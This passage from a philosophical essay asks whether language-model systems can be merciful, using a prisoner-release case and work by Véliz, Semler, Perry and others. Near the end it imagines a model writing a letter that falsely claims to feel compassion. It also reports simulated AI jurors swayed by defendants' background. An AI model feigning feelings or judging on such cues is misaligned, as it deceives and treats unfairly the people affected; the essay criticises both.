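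Her answer is sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. Like Hume, she thinks beliefs alone do not move anyone to act morally. She thinks a person who gives to charity after hearing a philosophical argument needs some visceral sense of how bad extreme poverty would be. They can get this by extrapolating from their own milder suffering.

Véliz requires a moral agent to know from experience what pleasure and pain are like, but not to be moved at the time of acting, as the compassion account does. The judge who weighs reasons feels nothing as she reads the file, but she meets Véliz's requirement because she has been ill and lonely at some time in her life. Kant's cold benefactor meets it too, since he patiently bears his own sufferings, as does Bahrami, who knew from experience what acid does. Every human example of mercy without compassion involves someone who has been hurt. Véliz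 could therefore accept everything Perry says about Calais and Tehran and still deny that a machine can be merciful.

She also argues, on practical grounds, that if we treat algorithms as moral agents, we will be tempted to blame them when things go wrong and excuse the people who designed and deployed them. She says punishing a robot would be a mere show. This is a good reason to be careful about whom we hold responsible, but it concerns the consequences of calling algorithms moral agents, and it would apply even to a machine that did respond to reasons.

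### The case for: agency without consciousness

Jen Semler, another philosopher at Oxford, asks us to imagine helping engineers build a robot that is a moral agent without making it conscious. She argues in *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (2025) that we could succeed, going through the abilities a moral agent needs one at a time.

Intentions do not seem to require experience. Someone who raises her arm may feel its weight, but she has no special feeling of intending to raise it, and on one influential theory an intention is largely a plan. Wanting something need not involve a feeling either, since a teacher can want a marker to write on the whiteboard without longing for it. In Semler's view, an agent can also have a usable concept of pain without having felt it. The robot could know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain changes what people do. It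 would lack only the knowledge of what pain feels like. Semler says we rely on this kind of concept too when we think about other people's pain.

She also answers the claim that an agent must "feel the pull" of its reasons. People often feel this pull, but they also decide many things without it, and sometimes have to decide against it. If we learned that someone had made a long series of sensible moral decisions without any influence from feeling, we would not conclude that they had been unresponsive to reasons.

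Psychopaths are a harder case for Semler. They can be good at reading other people's states of mind but do not share their feelings, and some philosophers cite them to argue that moral agency requires sharing feelings. Semler replies that psychopaths may be moral agents who behave badly, or may understand morality but lack the motivation to follow it. If they lack the motivation, their example tells us little about whether a machine could have concern for others without feeling, as Aquinas thought God did. Humans usually get that concern partly through feeling, so a person without the feeling often lacks the concern too.

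Semler's argument is convincing about agency in general, but mercy needs something more specific. Her unfeeling agent helps a stranger because it believes helping is right and wants to do what is right, which sounds like Kant's man of duty. Mercy is for the good of the person who receives it, so the robot would have to want the thief to be with her mother for the thief's sake. Semler's teacher wants a marker as a means to sharing her knowledge, and Semler thinks that even the wish to share knowledge has no particular feel. She concedes that the teacher's ultimate end may come with a felt state of fulfilment, but doubts that this feeling is part of the desire. The main question for mercy is whether anything without experience can care about a person as an end, and Semler says less about this than about beliefs and plans.

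She says she is not committed to the view that existing AI systems have moral concepts. If her account is right, a language model could be merciful in principle, and to tell whether a particular model is, we have to look at what it does.

### Looking for an intention

Perry's examples suggest what a plan might look like in a language model. Edward's plan needed the burghers to live, while the duellist's had nothing to do with her opponent. Suppose the prison rejects the thief's release order because a form is missing. The spreadsheet has printed its number and does nothing more. A model that can take several steps on its own might detect the rejection, fill in the form and resend the order, as someone would if the thief's release were part of their plan.

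But the model might plan only to finish its task. Companies train models to complete tasks, and one that resubmits the order may be no more concerned about the thief than the bandit was about the traveller whose brother paid him. We could test this with a case in which finishing the task would harm her. Suppose the model learns, just before it resubmits the order, that her former accomplices are waiting to kill her. Like Perry's mafia informer, she would be worse off released than in prison. A model aiming at her good would stop and warn someone, even though that left its task unfinished.

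Passing such tests would not prove that the model had intentions in Véliz's full sense. But we attribute intentions to people on much the same evidence, and the intention account requires very little else. If the model passed, it would be odd to accept that Edward showed mercy to the burghers but deny that the model showed mercy to the thief.

### Reasons or surface cues

The principled-judgment account needs evidence of a different kind. Semler thinks that responding to a reason includes being able to decide differently if the reasons were different. We can test this by changing the file. The model should become less willing to release the thief if the mother has recovered, but its answer should stay the same if only the thief's name, her politics or the style of her letter has changed. The judges would remember the file, so nobody can run this test properly on them, but we can easily give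 a model the same case a thousand times.

Background swayed Wu's simulated jurors more than remorse did, which is not encouraging. But Wu's instructions had shaped the sympathies of the characters the jurors were playing, so a model without a character might do better. Human judges also failed a test like this when they favoured Horvat over Vuković, yet we do not conclude that those judges can never respond to a reason. A model that fails in one setting may likewise succeed in another, and on this account its leniency would count as mercy only where it succeeds.

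Véliz also worries that a programmer who cannot tell a machine to avoid causing suffering may tell it to avoid making people cry, which will go wrong with children who need vaccinations. Even with an exception for vaccinations, the machine is still following a proxy for suffering. Graves and Compson (2024) are more hopeful, arguing in *Compassionate AI for Moral Decision-Making, Health, and Well-Being* that if developers made relieving suffering an explicit goal, AI would no longer have to pursue it by proxy.

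In the thief's case, the proxy would probably be the file. A model that reads only text has access to the mother's illness only through what people write about it, and a prisoner with a good lawyer will have a better letter. The judges depend on the file too, but they could visit the hospital or call the doctor. A model could respond perfectly to the reasons it is given and still be lenient mainly to people who describe their troubles well.

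### Whether the model had anything to overcome

Wu's simulated jurors did not meet Perry's reversal condition, although some of them gave harsher verdicts without the defendant's statement than with it. Wu gave the models the two versions of a case as alternatives and compared the answers, so a juror who heard the statement had not settled on the harsher verdict first and had no decision to reverse. The comparison shows what difference the statement made, as would comparing a judge who heard it with one who didn't.

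Some models write out their reasoning before they answer. Such a model might at first lean towards refusing release, then consider the mother's illness and grant it. Perry would ask whether those first lines expressed a motivation or were only a step in composing an answer. To establish that they expressed a motivation, researchers would have to show that the model would have refused if its reasoning had stopped there.

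If they did show it, Perry's condition would imply that a developer could make a model's leniency more like mercy by instructing it to start out hostile to every prisoner. The thief would still go home on the same day and for the same reason, but after a few lines of severity. It is hard to see why those lines would improve what she received, which is another reason to doubt that mercy requires a reversal.

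### Can mercy be automated?

According to UConn Law's *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Kiel Brennan-Marquez drew on old theological and philosophical debates in a February 2026 lecture on machines in the courtroom to ask how people and machines should divide the work of judging. Justice concerns what people deserve, while mercy is by definition undeserved, and legal rules cannot fully explain it. Machines may therefore help courts reach more consistent or more just outcomes, but mercy will be far harder to automate.

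This argument is persuasive about the spreadsheet. If any rule fixed in advance can only determine what a prisoner is entitled to, a formula that releases everyone with a dying parent makes the thief's release an entitlement. But nobody has written down the rule a language model follows, and its developers often can't explain why it gave one answer and not another. So the inexplicable part of mercy may be the easiest to reproduce. A random number generator's choices are inexplicable too, though, and the prisoners it released would not have received mercy. The argument is therefore incomplete without an explanation of what else, besides the absence of a rule, makes an undeserved gift merciful. The likely answer is some concern for the person who gets it.

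*The Compassionate Computer Algorithms, Sentencing, and Mercy* (2023) gives a more optimistic account of what an algorithm can include. It distinguishes "justice mercy", which adjusts a punishment to make it proportionate, from "pure mercy", which departs from justice and is unpredictable. When justice mercy only requires calculating what is proportionate, for example because a prisoner would suffer unusually harshly, a deductive algorithm, which applies stated rules, can handle it. Its rules would amount to Card's principle. Pure mercy would mainly need an inductive algorithm, which learns patterns from examples.

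An inductive algorithm would presumably learn from past decisions, including their mistakes. If past judges were kinder to prisoners who resembled them, the algorithm would learn to favor those prisoners. It could predict very accurately whom a merciful judge would spare and still have no concern for anyone. It might be sensible to release the thief on the basis of such a prediction, but somebody would have to decide to do so for her sake.

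### Whose mercy it would be

That somebody might be the official who put the system in place. Suppose a prison minister installs the model because she thinks too many prisoners miss the deaths of their parents, and tells it to give such losses great weight. She has never heard of the thief, but she has done what the moneylender did when he resolved to forgive anyone who fell ill. The model has carried out her resolution, so the release is her mercy.

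Now suppose that the minister installed the model to save money and gave it no guidance. Whoever wrote the spreadsheet had people like the thief in mind, but nobody in the ministry was thinking about dying parents. Neither were the developers, who trained a general-purpose system to be helpful and considerate and could not have foreseen this file. So either the model itself showed the thief mercy or nobody did.

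Véliz insists that people remain responsible for the tools they create and manage, but this does not mean they deserve credit for a tool's kindness. If the model releases a dangerous man and he kills someone, we can blame the minister for failing to test it, even though she never intended the killing. But no one can show mercy through negligence. Véliz quotes the philosopher Nomy Arpaly's view that people deserve praise for doing the right thing only if they do it for the reasons that make it right. So the thief may owe her freedom to a system that several people are responsible for, though none of them was merciful to her.

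Perry's idea of being at someone's mercy supports the same conclusion. A model's operator can rewrite its instructions, overrule it or replace it at any time. So there was always an effective check on the model, and the thief was at the mercy of whoever controlled it, not of the model itself. Perry allows, however, that low-level officials may be able to show mercy where the checks on them exist only on paper. His example is a health inspector who can overlook infractions at a restaurant if he wishes. A model that works through thousands of files while nobody reads its decisions is rather like that inspector.

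A judge might also sign the model's recommendation. If he reads it, thinks about the dying mother and agrees, the mercy is his, and the model has helped as a good clerk would. If he signs without reading it, he is in the position Biden's critics claimed Biden was in with the autopen, and his signature makes the release legal but not an act of mercy on his part.

### What the person spared receives

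The thief goes home to her mother whether a person or a language model opened the gate, but she may care which it was. In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin and colleagues (2025) tested how people value sympathy they believe comes from a machine, in nine studies with more than six thousand participants. People described emotional situations from their lives and received replies written by a language model, but some were told that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Those who thought a person had written it rated the reply as more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading it, than those who thought an AI had.

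The preference was strongest for replies that stressed shared feeling and care. It persisted when the researchers varied the length of the replies, the delay before they arrived and the model that wrote them. When people suspected that an AI had helped with a supposedly human reply, they valued it less.

These results are some evidence against Sverdlik's guess that a colleague would be no less pleased by a gesture of support from a man who had gone emotionally numb. The words were equally good in both conditions, and people still preferred them to come from a person. But telling someone that a reply came from an AI changes more than her beliefs about feeling. She may also conclude that nobody understood her, took any trouble over her or will remember her tomorrow. The numb man's colleague had no reason to think any of this, so the experiments do not show how people would value support from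 someone who lacked only the feeling.

The participants also received only words. A release order is valuable in itself, and nothing in the experiments suggests that prisoners would value their freedom less if a machine granted it. A letter sent with the order would be more likely to lose its value. If the ministry enclosed one in which the model spoke of deep compassion "as a mother", the thief might treasure it until she found out who had written it. She would still be free, but she would have reason to feel cheated, because she had been told that someone was moved by her story when perhaps nobody was.

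Graves and Compson, writing mainly about health care, report a similar dispute among ethicists. Some object that an AI that simulates sharing a patient's feelings deceives the patient, while others reply that robot companions can bring benefits without deception. The model doesn't have to deceive the thief either. If tests have shown that her mother's illness was the reason for her release, the model can tell her so without claiming that it was moved.

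A judge who uses a model to help write his remarks takes a different risk. Even if he sincerely pities the thief, she may discount his pity if she suspects that a machine wrote his words. Johnson argued that mercy's worth lies partly in the attachment it expresses, and her suspicion would make that attachment harder to convey.

Some recipients might prefer mercy from a machine. Graves and Compson cite research finding that some elderly patients in Japan preferred care from robots because they did not feel obliged to give anything back. Mercy can create a heavy obligation, as it did for Cinna. A prisoner might reasonably prefer to be released by a machine because she would owe it no thanks and would not have to weep in front of it.

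Sparrow, who objected that machine killing fails to respect an enemy's humanity, also objects to robotic care. He argues that even if old people chose robots and felt happier with them, their lives would go worse, because they would lack respect and real social relations. Graves and Compson agree that purely robotic care of the elderly would be dystopian, but they expect that some robotic care is inevitable and want it to be as compassionate as possible. The prisoner's position is somewhat different from the patient's, because she needs a decision more than company and can look for company elsewhere once she is free. But if a state condemned her through a human judge and then left it to a machine to detect that her mother was dying, she would have some grounds to think that no official considered her worth an afternoon of their time.
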